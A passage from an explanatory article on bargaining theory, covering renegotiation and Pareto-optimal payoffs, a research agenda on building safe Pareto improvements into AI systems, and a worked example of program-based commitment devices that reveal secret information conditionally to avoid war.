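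They also showed that this guarantees each player at least her lowest payoff among all the Pareto optimal outcomes. In Chicken, that is the −1 for swerving, which is far better than a crash. But when two people divide $100, one Pareto optimal outcome gives all the money to the other person, so renegotiation doesn't guarantee a player any of it. Renegotiation can prevent the worst damage from a conflict, but it doesn't settle how much each player gets.

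In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict involving AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Some supporters want developers to build such safeguards into AI systems early and let more capable systems work out how to bargain. Developers would have to add the safeguards before the systems made commitments that ruled them out.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

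Bargainers may also fight because one doesn't know how strong the other is. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. The first country has a 40% chance of being strong, in which case it would win a war 80% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and would win 40% of the time. The second country can't tell which, and it can make one offer.

The first country would get 60 on average from a war if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. If the second country offers 60, it avoids war for certain and keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak first country accepts and the second country keeps 80, but a strong one fights and the second country gets nothing on average. The low offer gives the second country 48 on average, so it makes that offer and risks the war.

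The strong country could show its battle plans to prove its strength. But suppose revealing them would reduce its chance of winning to 60%. A war would then be worth only 40 to it, and the second country would offer only 40. So the strong country keeps its plans secret and fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) studied a commitment device that can reveal information conditionally. The strong country's program reads the second country's program and reveals the plans only if that program is already bound to give, say, 70 to a strong country and 20 to a weak one. Otherwise the plans stay hidden and the countries bargain as before. If the condition is met, the strong country gets 70 instead of 60, the second country gets 30 instead of nothing, and a weak country still gets 20.

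They proved a folk theorem for such devices, with conditions under which the players can reach an outcome that leaves no gains unused once everyone's information is known. The programs must be able to read each other, and the information must be verifiable, because otherwise a weak country would claim to be strong. The protected hardware that Schlegel and Sun described might help the countries trust each other's programs, but it can't check whether a battle plan is genuine. The two countries must also agree on how much the strong country gets for revealing its plans. If its program requires 75 and the second country's program offers only 65, the plans stay secret and the countries go to war, although either amount would have left both better off.
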